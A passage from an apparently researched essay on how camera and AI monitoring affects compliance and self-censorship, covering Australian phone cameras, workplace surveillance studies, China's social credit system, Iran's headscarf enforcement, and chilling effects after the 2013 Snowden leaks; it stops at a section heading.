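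The state aims to check each registered vehicle at least 20 times a year on average. A driver who makes 1,000 trips a year would then pass a camera on about 2% of them, far below the 30% risk that Tyler cites as the level at which deterrence begins. But if that driver used a phone on one trip in ten, they would have an 88% chance of passing a camera with phone in hand at least once in the year, and could expect about two fines. This accumulation of risk over repeated trips may explain why the cameras seem to work so well.

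New South Wales extended its camera enforcement to seat belts in July 2024. In the first 21 days it issued more than 11,400 penalties, and the offence rate was about two and a half times what officials had expected, according to the NSW Government's *Seatbelt cameras reveal alarming rate of offences*. After a year and 140 million vehicle checks, the NSW Government's *Buckle up* reported a 60% drop in offences. About 88% of the fines were for wearing a belt incorrectly, so many people may simply have learned what the rule required.

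The number of fines can rise while offences fall. The motoring organisation NRMA counted almost 70,000 seat-belt fines in the first seven months of 2025, up from about 28,000 in the same months of 2024, but cameras had enforced the rule in only one of the 2024 months. The effect on safety is harder to judge. In 2024, 34 people died on the state's roads without a seat belt, and by about the middle of 2025, 11 more had died that way. Chance alone would produce a half-year figure that low roughly one time in ten.

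In *Camera or cop* (Truelove, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 292 surveyed drivers rated police officers as fairer than AI cameras at enforcing the phone ban, particularly for listening, respect and politeness. The differences were small to moderate. Cameras issued more than six times as many phone fines in Australia as police did in 2022, so most drivers who get one have no chance to explain themselves at the roadside. Compliance improved even though drivers rated the cameras as less fair.

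### Monitoring at work

The average benefit of monitoring workers seems to be close to zero. Eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States track the productivity of individual workers, according to a New York Times investigation cited by Scientific American.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples, many of which probably overlap with Ravid's. The table gives the correlation between being monitored and each outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

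| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.10 |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful conduct | not measured | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.19 between monitoring and stress is modest. If an employer monitored half its staff, about 58% of the monitored workers and 42% of the others would be in the more stressed half of the staff. Ravid and colleagues published a larger analysis in 2023, with 94 samples, and again found more stress and no evidence of better performance.

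Monitoring at work is linked to slightly more rule-breaking, although it is meant to reduce it. Siegel and colleagues suggest that workers may see monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate. Rule-breaking could also lead to monitoring, since a firm with a theft problem has more reason to install cameras.

Results vary widely around these averages. In the 2020 analysis, monitoring for administrative or safety purposes had a correlation of 0.20 with task performance, while monitoring with no stated purpose had one of −0.05, which was not significant. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) randomly assigned digital surveillance to workers in an online labour market. On average, it had no significant effect on output, but output fell when managers started or stopped surveillance because of a worker's productivity without explaining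 that this was the reason.

Field studies show that monitored workers can comply and still do worse. In 2019 a Chinese supplier of baby products gave its sales staff phones that tracked their visits to shops. A technical glitch delayed some of the phones, so researchers could compare monitored staff with colleagues still waiting for theirs. Sales rose by about 4.75%, according to George Mason University's *Are salespeople more effective when they’re being monitored?* (2025), but the best sellers' sales fell. They made more visits, as the tracking seemed to require, and spread their time across less profitable shops. The study's paper, *Is IT That You Can’t Learn, Or You Won’t Learn?*, attributes the gains among weaker sellers mainly to effort, not new skills.

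American lorry drivers responded to monitoring in a more dangerous way. Since December 2017, the US government has required most lorries to carry an electronic device that records working hours and is hard to falsify. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller analysed four million roadside inspections, using eight large firms that had installed the devices years earlier as a comparison group. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, violations of the working-hours rules at firms with a single lorry fell by 43%, but violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, rose by 26%. Crashes among small firms did not fall and may have risen. Drivers who earn by distance and can no longer work extra hours in secret have a reason to drive faster.

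Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, disputed this in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, saying that speeding violations across the industry had fallen dramatically. His figures had no comparison group.

Compliance can also fade. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, followed 71 units in 42 hospitals, where staff wore badges that recorded each use of a hand-sanitiser dispenser. The units started at different times, so the researchers could compare them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, use rose from 28.4 to 46 times a day per bed when tracking began. It kept rising for 20 months, but by the third year it had returned to its first-month level. In nine units that stopped tracking individuals, hand-washing fell below its level before the badges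 were introduced. The researchers suspect that outside pressure had replaced the staff's own motivation.

### Human and algorithmic supervisors

Most of this evidence concerns data that a manager eventually reads. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, tested whether people react differently when software judges them. In two of their four experiments, students invented theme-park attractions over a video call. Some believed a research assistant was monitoring them, and others believed an AI was, although the "AI" was an account the researchers had set up. Both groups got a message that they were not producing enough ideas.

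In the first of these experiments, students under the supposed AI produced 6.1 ideas each, against 8.4 under the human, and 31% of them criticised the monitoring, against 7%. But the human had left the call and come back to speak to them, while the AI had stayed throughout and written to them. The researchers removed these differences in the next experiment, with 117 students. Those under the AI still produced 20% fewer ideas, compared with 27% fewer in the first experiment, and 12% of them criticised the monitoring, against none under the human. They also felt less free, which statistically accounted for the criticism but not for the lower output, so why they produced less is unclear.

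In the largest experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. When the monitoring was for evaluation, those monitored by an algorithm felt less free than those monitored by a person. They were also slightly more inclined to quit, though this difference was only marginally significant. Both differences disappeared when the monitoring was meant to give workers feedback for their own development.

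Every group in these experiments was monitored, so they show that people did worse under an AI than under a person, but not whether AI monitoring is worse than none. The tasks also took only minutes, and a student who resents the machine at first might get used to it in a year. In a newer experiment, *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), Almog and colleagues found that workers produced more when an AI evaluated them, but at lower quality. The results differ on quantity, but both show that workers respond to who is judging them as well as to the chance of detection. One reason may be that people expect software to ignore context. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden argue in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025) that this expectation is central to how online workers respond.

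### China's social credit system

China has no single national score for each citizen, although its social credit system is the usual example of scoring a whole population. The central government's 2014 plan aimed to make people, companies and officials more trustworthy, and ministries, courts and cities then built separate systems. Foreign reports often confused these state systems with Sesame Credit, a commercial rating run by the payment company Ant Group.

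The state's largest effort covers companies. Each has an 18-digit code that links its licences, inspections, fines and court cases, and regulators can inspect firms with bad records more often. Individuals mostly encounter the system through blacklists. The best known is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who have not obeyed a court judgment, usually an order to repay a debt. People on it cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Passengers need identity documents to buy these tickets, so the booking system can block the sale.

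Local pilots came closer to the popular image. Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, started residents with 1,000 points, added points for things like volunteering, deducted them for offences, and graded people from AAA to D. Local officials recorded much of the information by hand, so the scheme involved little AI monitoring. The central government later restrained the pilots. In 2019 its planning agency said cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. Guidance from 2020 required blacklists and penalties to have a basis in law, and 23 further measures in March 2025 continued the move towards uniform national rules. The European Union, by contrast, has banned some forms of social scoring.

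There is little evidence of how the court blacklist affects behaviour. By the end of 2018, according to official figures, it had blocked 17.5 million purchases of plane tickets and 5.5 million of high-speed rail tickets, and about 3.5 million listed people had met their obligations. Nobody has shown how many of them would have done so anyway. In 2024 the courts added about 2.5 million names, 23% fewer than in 2023. The drop could mean that more people were paying or that judges were listing fewer of those who did not.

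A 2018 online survey of 2,209 people by the political scientist Genia Kostka found that 80% approved of social credit systems and 1% disapproved. Some respondents may have hidden their disapproval because they lived in an authoritarian state, and others may not have known much about what they were approving. In a later experiment by Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao with 750 Chinese students, support fell among those who read about the system's potential for repression. Approval therefore seems to depend partly on people seeing the system as a way to deal with cheats and debtors.

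Severin Engelmann and colleagues examined about 195,000 records and 942 reports on official websites in 2019. They found that the authorities clearly described the conduct that led to a blacklist but only vaguely described the conduct they rewarded. A debtor therefore knows exactly how to get off the list, while a resident whose score depends on being a good citizen has to guess, much like the sales staff who guessed what would count in their favor on the tracker.

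### Iran's headscarf law

Iran has used some of the same tools to enforce its rule that women cover their hair in public, which much of the population rejects. In 2022 Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her over her headscarf, and protests spread across the country. In April 2023 the police began to rely more on cameras, which let them identify women without confronting them in the street.

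Much of the enforcement targets car owners. When a camera or an informant reports an unveiled woman in a car, the police text a warning to the registered owner, and they can order the car off the road if it happens again. In the first two months they sent almost a million warnings and about 133,000 immobilisation orders, according to their spokesman. They also confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 people they described as repeat offenders to the courts. That is about one immobilisation order for every seven or eight warnings, and one court referral for every 250.

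In March 2025 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran described a wider system. A state-backed phone app called Nazer lets approved members of the public report a vehicle's number plate, location and time, and alerts the police. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to cover women in ambulances, taxis and public transport. The mission also reported drones watching public places and facial recognition at the entrance of Amirkabir University in Tehran. A stricter law, with prison terms of up to ten years, was due to take effect in December 2024, but the Supreme National Security Council suspended it.

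Women continued to defy the rule, and journalists in Tehran in 2025 described women without headscarves as a common sight. The suspension of the stricter law suggests that leaders feared the reaction to enforcing it. No one has published a reliable count of uncovered women by city and year, so the effect of the cameras is unknown, though they may well have kept some women covered, especially students and those who depend on a car for work. Enforcement also pressured drivers and shopkeepers, who risked losing a vehicle or a business over what someone else wore.

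Opposition to the rule was widespread before the cameras. In a 2020 online survey by GAMAAN, a research group based in the Netherlands, 72% of respondents opposed compulsory headscarves. The group recruited people through social media, so the figure is probably too high, but opposition would still be substantial if the true figure were 20 points lower.

### Clear rules, likely penalties and consent

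The Australian cameras enforce a clear rule with a modest penalty that a persistent offender can hardly avoid, and few drivers would defend texting at the wheel. Iran's rule is also fairly clear, but the penalty is unpredictable and can be severe, and many women reject the rule. Because the severity of the penalty, its predictability and public acceptance of the rule all differ between the two countries, comparing them cannot show which matters most, and evidence from within each setting is more helpful.

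The size of the penalty seems to matter least. Phone use in South Australia fell by almost three quarters while the only consequence was a letter. A credible prospect of repeated fines was enough, which fits deterrence research showing that certainty of punishment matters more than severity.

Whether people accept a rule probably affects how much their compliance depends on monitoring. In the hospitals, tracking raised hand-washing most in units where staff already held each other accountable for it. Nagin and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2002 from a field experiment at an American telephone fundraising company. When workers believed that managers were checking fewer of their calls, a significant share cheated more, and these tended to be workers who thought their employer unfair and uncaring.

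People can accept a rule while disliking how it is enforced. Drivers thought cameras were less fair than police officers but still put their phones down. Enforcement that feels fairer can still improve compliance. Truelove and colleagues cite an experiment in Queensland in which some drivers caught speeding by a camera received a letter written to show respect and explain the reasons for the rule. Those over 25 were 11% less likely to speed again in the next year than drivers who got the standard letter. The change cost almost nothing and did not affect the chance of being caught.

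A clear rule matters most when software applies it. A camera can detect whether a belt crosses the shoulder, but a phone's location is weak evidence of whether a salesperson served a shop well. The less closely a measurement fits its purpose, the more easily people can satisfy the system without doing what its owner wants. Even when the measurement is precise, people can do this if they still gain by breaking a rule nobody is monitoring, as the lorry drivers did.

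AI monitoring should therefore increase compliance most with narrow, visible rules that most people already accept and can easily follow. A government that used it to enforce a contested rule would probably have to impose harsher penalties or also go after employers, drivers and families, and keep doing so. Better detection would help it identify more precisely who was disobeying, but in Iran that was not enough to make them stop.

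## What people searched for and read after the 2013 surveillance leaks

Speed cameras and workplace trackers enforce rules, but surveillance may also discourage people from doing things that break no rules, such as reading an encyclopedia article about car bombs. The surveillance leaks of June 2013 gave researchers a chance to look for this chilling effect in records of what people read and searched for.

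On 6 June the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* began publishing classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from nine internet companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple. Microsoft had been part of PRISM since 2007 and Google since 2009. The documents also revealed a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over records of its customers' calls.

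The leaks made people aware of surveillance that already existed. A 2014 Pew survey cited in *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that 87% of American adults had heard at least something about the government collecting information on calls and emails. Researchers treat the leaks as a natural experiment because their timing was unrelated to what people wanted to look up. Evidence of the leaks' effects also mattered in court, because in February 2013 the US Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance after finding the alleged harm too speculative.

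### Counting views of 48 Wikipedia articles

Penney took 48 terms from the "terrorism" section of a list of words that the US Department of Homeland Security looks for on social media. He matched them to English-language Wikipedia articles, including "dirty bomb", "Taliban" and "Nigeria", and counted the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled more than 81 million. He also had 415 people recruited online rate the topics from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 1.95 for the chance of getting into trouble with the government and 2.62 for avoiding the topic if they knew the government was watching.

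Penney analysed the views as an interrupted time series. Researchers using this method follow one set of figures through an event and estimate two effects, a sudden change in level and a change in trend. For 47 of the articles (the missing one is about Hamas), his estimates give this formula:

views in a month = 2,289,153 + 41,421 × month − 693,617 − 67,513 × months since the leaks

The last two terms apply only from June 2013, which is month 18 and the first month since the leaks. For that month, the formula gives 3.03 million views without those terms and 2.27 million with them, which is 25% lower. Views rose by 41,421 a month before the leaks and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards (41,421 − 67,513). For August 2014, the formula gives 1.91 million views, compared with 3.61 million if the old growth had continued.

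That last gap, 47%, is much less certain than the drop in June because it rests on the assumption that interest in terrorism would have kept growing at the same pace for another 15 months, which nobody can check.

### One article changes the trend

With all 48 articles included, the immediate drop was larger, more than 30%, but views then kept rising by about 11,500 a month, and the change in trend was not statistically significant. The difference comes from the article on Hamas. It had about 72,000 views in a typical month, but 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, both months when Israel and Hamas were at war. Because the second spike came near the end of the data, it pushed the trend upwards.

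The evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving out this one article. Doing so is reasonable, since the wars clearly caused the spikes, and Penney reports the results both ways. The article is about a group that the US government classes as terrorist, yet it drew more than a million views in one month a year after the leaks, which shows that fear of surveillance has limits. Penney suggests that people's wish to understand the war outweighed their worries, or that the war brought in readers who had never been worried.

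### Which articles lost readers

Penney then compared the 30 articles that raters found most sensitive with articles that should not worry anyone. The table shows each group's immediate drop as a share of the May 2013 level implied by his estimates, so some percentages differ slightly from his.

| English Wikipedia articles | Drop in June 2013 | Monthly trend before | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
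| 48 related to terrorism | 32% | +47,000 | +12,000 |
| 47, without Hamas | 23% | +41,000 | −26,000 |
| 30 most sensitive | 25% | +26,000 | −12,000 |
| 23 on domestic security | 20% | +3,000 | −4,000 |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | −11,000 | −9,000 |
| 26 of the most popular | 7% | −48,000 | +129,000 |
| All articles | 15% | +114 million | +67 million |

The trend changed significantly only for the groups of 47 and 30 articles, which is consistent with a chilling effect. The immediate drop is harder to interpret, because views of the whole encyclopedia fell by 15% in the same month. Penney subtracts this from the fall of nearly 25% in the 47 articles and attributes the remaining 10 points to the leaks. Articles on domestic security, such as those about the coast guard and air marshals, fell by 20%. Penney describes that drop as not significant, but its p-value in his table is 0.010. When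 he corrected for the tendency of each month's views to resemble the previous month's, the domestic security drop shrank to 7% and was no longer significant, while the drop for the 30 sensitive articles stayed at 25%.

As with the Burnley cameras, the size of the effect depends on the comparison group. It is large when measured against articles on infrastructure and small against the whole encyclopedia.

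A comparison within the 47 articles gives less support to the chilling explanation. Views of the 30 most sensitive articles, such as "car bomb" and "improvised explosive device", fell by 25%. Subtracting Penney's estimates for these 30 from those for all 47 shows that views of the other 17, which include the articles on Iran, Pakistan, Nigeria, pirates and nationalism, fell by about 22%. Those 17 also account for about two thirds of the views lost in June 2013. If fear of the government caused the drop, the articles that worried people most should have lost a clearly larger share of their views.

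### Google searches in eleven countries

Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, saw many reasons to expect the leaks to have no effect on what people typed into Google, as she explained in a note published in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. She and Alex Marthews of the non-profit Digital Fourth tested for an effect anyway. For *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), they collected weekly search figures for 282 terms throughout 2013, in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, Google's most popular searches of the year, and a group of young professionals, who suggested 101 potentially embarrassing terms. Priceonomics gives "escorts" and "gender reassignment" as examples of personally sensitive terms.

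Nearly 6,000 people each rated one term for how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government, a friend or others. Marthews and Tucker then compared the change in searches for terms with above-average ratings to the change for the rest. This is difference-in-differences applied to search terms instead of towns. The table gives the results in points on Google's search index, which averaged about 13 across all the terms and countries.

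| Terms with an above-average risk of | United States | Ten other countries |
|---|---|---|
| trouble with the government | 3.3 points lower | 1.9 points lower |
| trouble with a friend | no significant change | 0.5 points lower |

Across all eleven countries, searches for terms that might cause trouble with the government fell by about two points. Marthews and Tucker put the drop at roughly 10%, although two points out of 13 is nearer 15%. Penney cites a 5% drop from another version of their paper. According to StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), an early version found a small change in the United States and none elsewhere. The direction of the American result has been stable, but its size and the results for other countries have varied with the analysis.

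Americans cut back on searches that might interest the government but not on merely embarrassing ones, while people in other countries cut back on both. If people were reacting to PRISM, the American pattern makes sense, since an intelligence agency has little interest in embarrassing searches. The pattern abroad is harder to explain, because the law behind PRISM is aimed at foreigners outside the United States. They had more reason to worry about the government, yet they cut back less than Americans did on searches that might interest it. Google was also a minor search engine in China and South Korea, so its figures for those countries are a poor guide to what people there searched for.

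A term could be rated above average for trouble with the government without seeming dangerous. The Homeland Security terms, which included "agriculture", averaged only 1.62 out of 5 on this rating, and the embarrassing terms averaged 1.59. The study therefore mostly compares terms that seemed slightly risky with terms that seemed harmless. This makes an effect of 10% more surprising and is a reason to look hard for other causes.

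### Fear or fading news

Two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, less than two months before the leaks. Interest in bombs and extremist groups would have jumped after the attack and faded by the summer, whatever the NSA was doing. Views of Penney's 30 most sensitive articles fit this account fairly well. He estimates that they rose from about 470,000 in January 2012 to 890,000 in May 2013, then fell to about 480,000 by August 2014. Comparing these articles with ones on bridges and airports can't correct for this, because terrorist attacks do not affect how many people read about bridges and airports.

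Marthews and Tucker repeated their analysis using only the five weeks before the leaks and the five weeks after. That window began more than two weeks after the bombing, when much of the extra interest had probably passed. The American effect was almost the same size, at 2.0 index points for each step on the rating scale compared with 2.2 over the whole year. The fall therefore happened close to the time of the leaks, although interest in the bombing could still have been fading in May.

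Another of their checks could not have worked. They controlled for the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA in each country each week, and concluded that media coverage did not drive the results. But the control had the same value for every search term in a given country and week, so it could not affect a comparison between terms, and the estimates with and without it are identical to three decimal places. It also counted stories about surveillance, whereas the rival explanation concerns news about terrorism.

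Seasonal changes are a bigger problem for the Wikipedia study than for the Google study. Penney's formula doesn't account for the time of year, and people may use an encyclopedia less when schools and universities are on holiday. June to August made up six of the 15 months after the leaks but only three of the 17 before. Marthews and Tucker tested the Google data for a seasonal effect by treating June 2012 as the date of the leaks, and found no significant change.

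Google publishes an index of each term's share of all searches in a place and period, scaled from 0 to 100, but not the number of searches. If a thousand people a day kept searching for "nerve agent" while total searches grew by a tenth, the index for that term would fall by about 9% even though nobody had stopped searching for it. Comparing terms with each other removes most of this problem, because growth in the total lowers every term's share in the same proportion. But the number of searches that disappeared cannot be calculated from the index. Penney's study has an advantage here because it uses Wikipedia's raw counts, from which the number of lost article views can be estimated.

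Penney's study covered only 48 articles, but they drew millions of views a month. A more serious limitation is that both studies rely on the same leaks and partly on the same government list, so they are not two independent tests. Studying a second sudden disclosure, at a time when terrorism was not in the news, would show much more than adding another thousand articles.

The effect may also have been short-lived. Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* used Google data to show that searches for the NSA soared after the leaks, then fell to about twice their earlier level. People can keep avoiding a topic after they stop following the story that made them wary, but Marthews and Tucker's data end in December 2013 and Penney's in August 2014, too early to show whether they did.

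The leaks probably had a modest, immediate chilling effect on searches in the United States, perhaps reducing them by 5% to 15% for terms that people associate with government interest. The larger, longer-lasting effect on reading that Penney found is less certain.

### Who the missing readers were

The main strength of both studies is that they use traffic records, which capture behaviour without relying on people to report it. In a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans, 70.7% believed that the government was monitoring Muslims' internet activity, but 89.1% said they had not changed their own, according to Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*. Respondents may have been unwilling to admit a change to a stranger, or they may not have changed anything.

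But Wikipedia's traffic records count page views rather than people, so a drop of 700,000 could mean 700,000 people each reading one article fewer or a much smaller group staying away altogether. Penney's figures also do not show which countries the readers were in. A 10% fall spread across all readers would be a small change in habits, but if it were concentrated among Muslim readers, journalists or activists, some of them would have almost stopped reading about these subjects, which would matter far more for dissent.

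The records also don't show what readers lost. Someone mildly curious about dirty bombs who decided not to read about them lost very little, while a student who changed dissertation topics lost a lot. Either person might have found the same information in a book or on another website. The 47 articles also made up only about 0.03% of English Wikipedia's roughly ten billion monthly views, so the drop in views was tiny as a share of everything people read there.

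What people feared is also uncertain. Penney knew of no evidence that anyone had been prosecuted for reading Wikipedia, so he doubts that fear of prosecution fully explains the drop. He thinks people were more worried about being labelled as deviant or having their records exposed, and he later developed this into a broader theory of conformity. If he is right, surveillance can have a chilling effect even when no one has seen a penalty applied. Australian drivers who cut their phone use, by contrast, knew that fines were coming.

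Monitoring, like street cameras, can deter only people who know about it. People learned about PRISM from the leaks, but the leaks described surveillance of everyone rather than of particular people. In a later chapter, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker accept that a police car at the roadside sends a driver a stronger signal than mass digital surveillance does, because it shows interest in that driver. AI monitoring could combine the two by scanning everything and then warning particular people. Reactions to the 2013 leaks might therefore underestimate its chilling effect, though no one has tested that.

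### Private search engines and encrypted tools

Some of the searches missing from Google may have moved to other search engines, much as thieves can move to a street without cameras. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, grew after the leaks, but at the end of 2013 it had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google. Marthews and Tucker conclude that switching was too rare to matter. That holds if people moved all their searches, but some may have kept using Google for everything except awkward searches. Because those are a very small share of all searches, a few people doing this could account for some of the fall.

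The most detailed evidence on privacy tools comes from *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015), which tracked web users, mainly in the United States, from May 2013 to January 2014. It covered Bing searches, visits to web pages, browser settings and the use of two tools that hide a user's identity. The better known tool, Tor, passes traffic through several computers to hide where it came from. Tor's American user base grew by at most 10%, or 15,000 people, and only in the third to fifth weeks after the leaks.

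Worldwide, Tor's daily users rose from under one million to more than five million in the summer and autumn of 2013, then settled at two to three million. But Preibusch attributes the September surge to criminals misusing the network. Even at its peak, Tor had only about one user for every 500 daily Google searches. Use of the other tool, Anonymox, more than doubled over the year, but the leaks caused no visible jump.

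Interest in privacy also faded quickly. The share of Bing users who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the week after the leaks, while the share who searched for the royal baby rose by 1.5 points on the day Prince George was born. Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75% at first but were back to normal by the fifth week. Preibusch concludes that the leaks had a small and short-lived effect on what people did about privacy, even though newspapers kept covering the leaks.

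Preibusch's finding and Penney's can both be true, although Penney treats them as rivals. Preibusch measured whether people took an interest in privacy or acted to protect it, while Penney, like Marthews and Tucker, measured whether people avoided sensitive topics. Avoiding a topic takes no effort, whereas Tor is slow and unfamiliar, so a person could easily stop searching for "nerve agent" without ever installing Tor.

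Website owners probably did more to hide traffic than their visitors did. The encrypted share of web traffic rose sharply after the leaks, and the site usually decides whether to encrypt. Encryption stops someone tapping the connection from reading a page's contents, but it doesn't protect users if the company at the other end hands over its records, as PRISM required. If a search engine or chatbot provider used AI to monitor its users, they would have to switch to another service to get any protection, and very few switched in 2013.

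## Experiments and surveys on self-censorship

Traffic records suggest that some people turned away from sensitive topics after the 2013 leaks, but don't show who they were or what worried them. To find out, researchers have run experiments that remind some participants of surveillance but not others. They have also asked people whether surveillance has made them more careful.

### A reminder of the NSA

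The best-known experiment concerns the spiral of silence, people's tendency to keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them. Elizabeth Stoycheff wanted to know whether surveillance strengthens this tendency online, according to Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*.

In January 2015, 255 American adults from a commercial survey panel took part in an experiment. Of these, 121 were randomly chosen to read a notice three times. It said that the researchers would try to keep their answers confidential but could not stop the NSA from monitoring people's online activities. All participants then saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State group in Iraq. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to like it, share it, comment on it or write their own post about the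 strikes. They also rated their own support for the strikes and the support they expected from "most Americans". The gap between those two ratings measured how much each person felt in the minority.

On average, the notice had no significant effect on willingness to speak, even among people who felt they were in the minority. She found an effect only when she also considered whether participants thought online surveillance was justified. Among people who had read the notice and thought surveillance was justified, those who felt they were in the minority were less willing to speak. If that is right, people who say they have nothing to hide are the most likely to conform.

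This is thin evidence for such an influential idea. With 255 people, the notice would have had to change the average rating by about 0.8 points out of 10 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest effect on everyone. The pattern it did find depends on dividing a small sample by two opinions. Participants gave both opinions after the notice, which may have changed how justified they thought surveillance was. They were also only predicting what they would do about an imaginary post.

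In a later experiment with 540 Americans, Stoycheff changed a website's privacy policy to mention either cookies, which track visitors, or content moderation. Mentioning either one made people feel worse, but only mentioning cookies made them less willing to express political views. When the policy justified either practice by national security, people were somewhat less afraid but no more willing to speak, so reassuring people about surveillance may not stop them from censoring themselves.

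### Six weeks of reminders in Switzerland

*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which recruited 827 people representative of German-speaking Swiss internet users. Every three days for six weeks, each person received a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject, such as dating, health apps or abortion. Each time, there was a 70% chance that both would mention the collection of personal data. For example, one control article described new abortion bans in American states, while the surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans. Participants thought the study was about reading the news.

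After each article, people rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject online. The researchers also asked them to search for related information and paste in a link, and to answer a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against Covid. They could decline either request by saying they did not feel comfortable. These two requests measured behavior, though only within a study.

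All three measures fell after the surveillance articles. Comfort with sharing an opinion dropped by 0.17 points. The estimates imply that a person's chance of searching would fall from 50% to about 47%, and their chance of answering the personal question from 50% to about 44%. These effects are small. The difference between men and women in comfort with sharing opinions was 0.36 points, about twice the effect of the articles.

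The articles may also have worked in a way the researchers did not intend. They raised people's sense of being watched by only about 0.04 points out of 5, much less than they lowered comfort. Either the questions about being watched were too general to detect the change, or something else in the articles made people cautious. A story about data that might expose an abortion, for example, gives readers a specific reason to avoid that topic, apart from any general feeling of being watched. The researchers also dropped two of the 19 topics because the articles on them had not made people feel more watched.

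Festic and colleagues also compared people who happened to receive many surveillance articles with people who received fewer. Those who received more were less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or answering personal questions. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the reactions were mostly momentary. But nearly everyone received between 9 and 17 of these articles, so exposure varied little. The estimate for sharing opinions is compatible with no effect and with one several times larger than 0.17, so this null result is almost no evidence about lasting harm.

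### Kazakhstan: who stops answering

A reminder of surveillance is more threatening in a country that punishes dissent. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, less than two years after security forces killed hundreds of people during mass protests. One group read that the government could access information about their online activity, another read that encryption protected their answers, and a control group read only standard instructions. Karpa asked all three groups whether certain things were justified and counted how many people chose "prefer not to answer".

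| Is this justified? | Declined to answer, control group | Change after surveillance reminder: declined | "Justified" | "Not justified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining protests for political change | 28.6% | +4.0 points | −2.5 | −1.4 |
| Helping Russia avoid sanctions | 31.7% | +2.5 points | −0.4 | −2.1 |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 31.6% | +3.2 points | +0.9 | −4.2 |

On average, the reminder raised refusals by 3.3 percentage points, so about one in 20 people who would otherwise have answered declined to. The effect was clear for the protest question, marginal for the invasion question and not significant for the sanctions question. The reminder did not affect responses to a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week.

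The last two columns show that expressed support for protest fell by about 8% of its original level, and expressed opposition by about 4%. On the invasion, nearly all the lost answers came from people who would have called it unjustified. Differences this small could be chance, but if they are real, a government that reminds people of surveillance makes opinion look more favourable to it than it is and leads its critics to underestimate how many people agree with them.

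The promise of encryption made no difference. Karpa suggests that people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, or that the promise was less striking than the threat. Participants may also have doubted the promise, because Karpa paid them through their phone numbers and Kazakhstan requires people to register SIM cards with an identity document.

That arrangement also affects who took part. People recruited through social media adverts who agree to discuss protest for about $1.50 are probably less afraid than the average citizen. The comparison between groups is still sound, because only 25 people dropped out after reading the messages. But the most frightened people never took part, so the experiment measures only how much more cautious a fairly bold group became after reading one sentence.

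### Experiments and laws with no visible effect

Other studies have found weaker chilling effects. Festic and colleagues summarise an experiment by Stubenvoll and Binder in which 500 Austrian students, mostly women, learned how companies collect data or how to protect themselves. None of the lessons significantly changed their behaviour, and the students who had learned facts about data collection became less inhibited over time. It seems that knowledge about monitoring does not always frighten people, and it may help them judge which risks are real.

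New laws have also had smaller effects than critics feared. When Germany began requiring social networks to remove hate speech, Maaß and colleagues found that for two months a slightly larger share of comments disappeared from ten public Facebook pages, but they found no other sign of self-censorship in more than seven million comments. In Hong Kong, Mak and colleagues surveyed the same 504 people before and after the national security law and found no direct effect on political expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they also managed their privacy more carefully and became more engaged in politics.

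None of these experiments tested AI monitoring or what people will tell a chatbot. The nearest evidence is from experiments on AI supervisors at work, which measured workers' output, not their speech. A chatbot company could easily test this directly. It could tell some users that software scans their conversations, others that staff may read them, and the rest nothing new, then count each group's questions about health, crime and politics over the following months. Users ask chatbots things they would not ask another person, so such notices might change behavior more on a chatbot than on Facebook, where people already expect an audience.

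### Fear of punishment or fear of standing out

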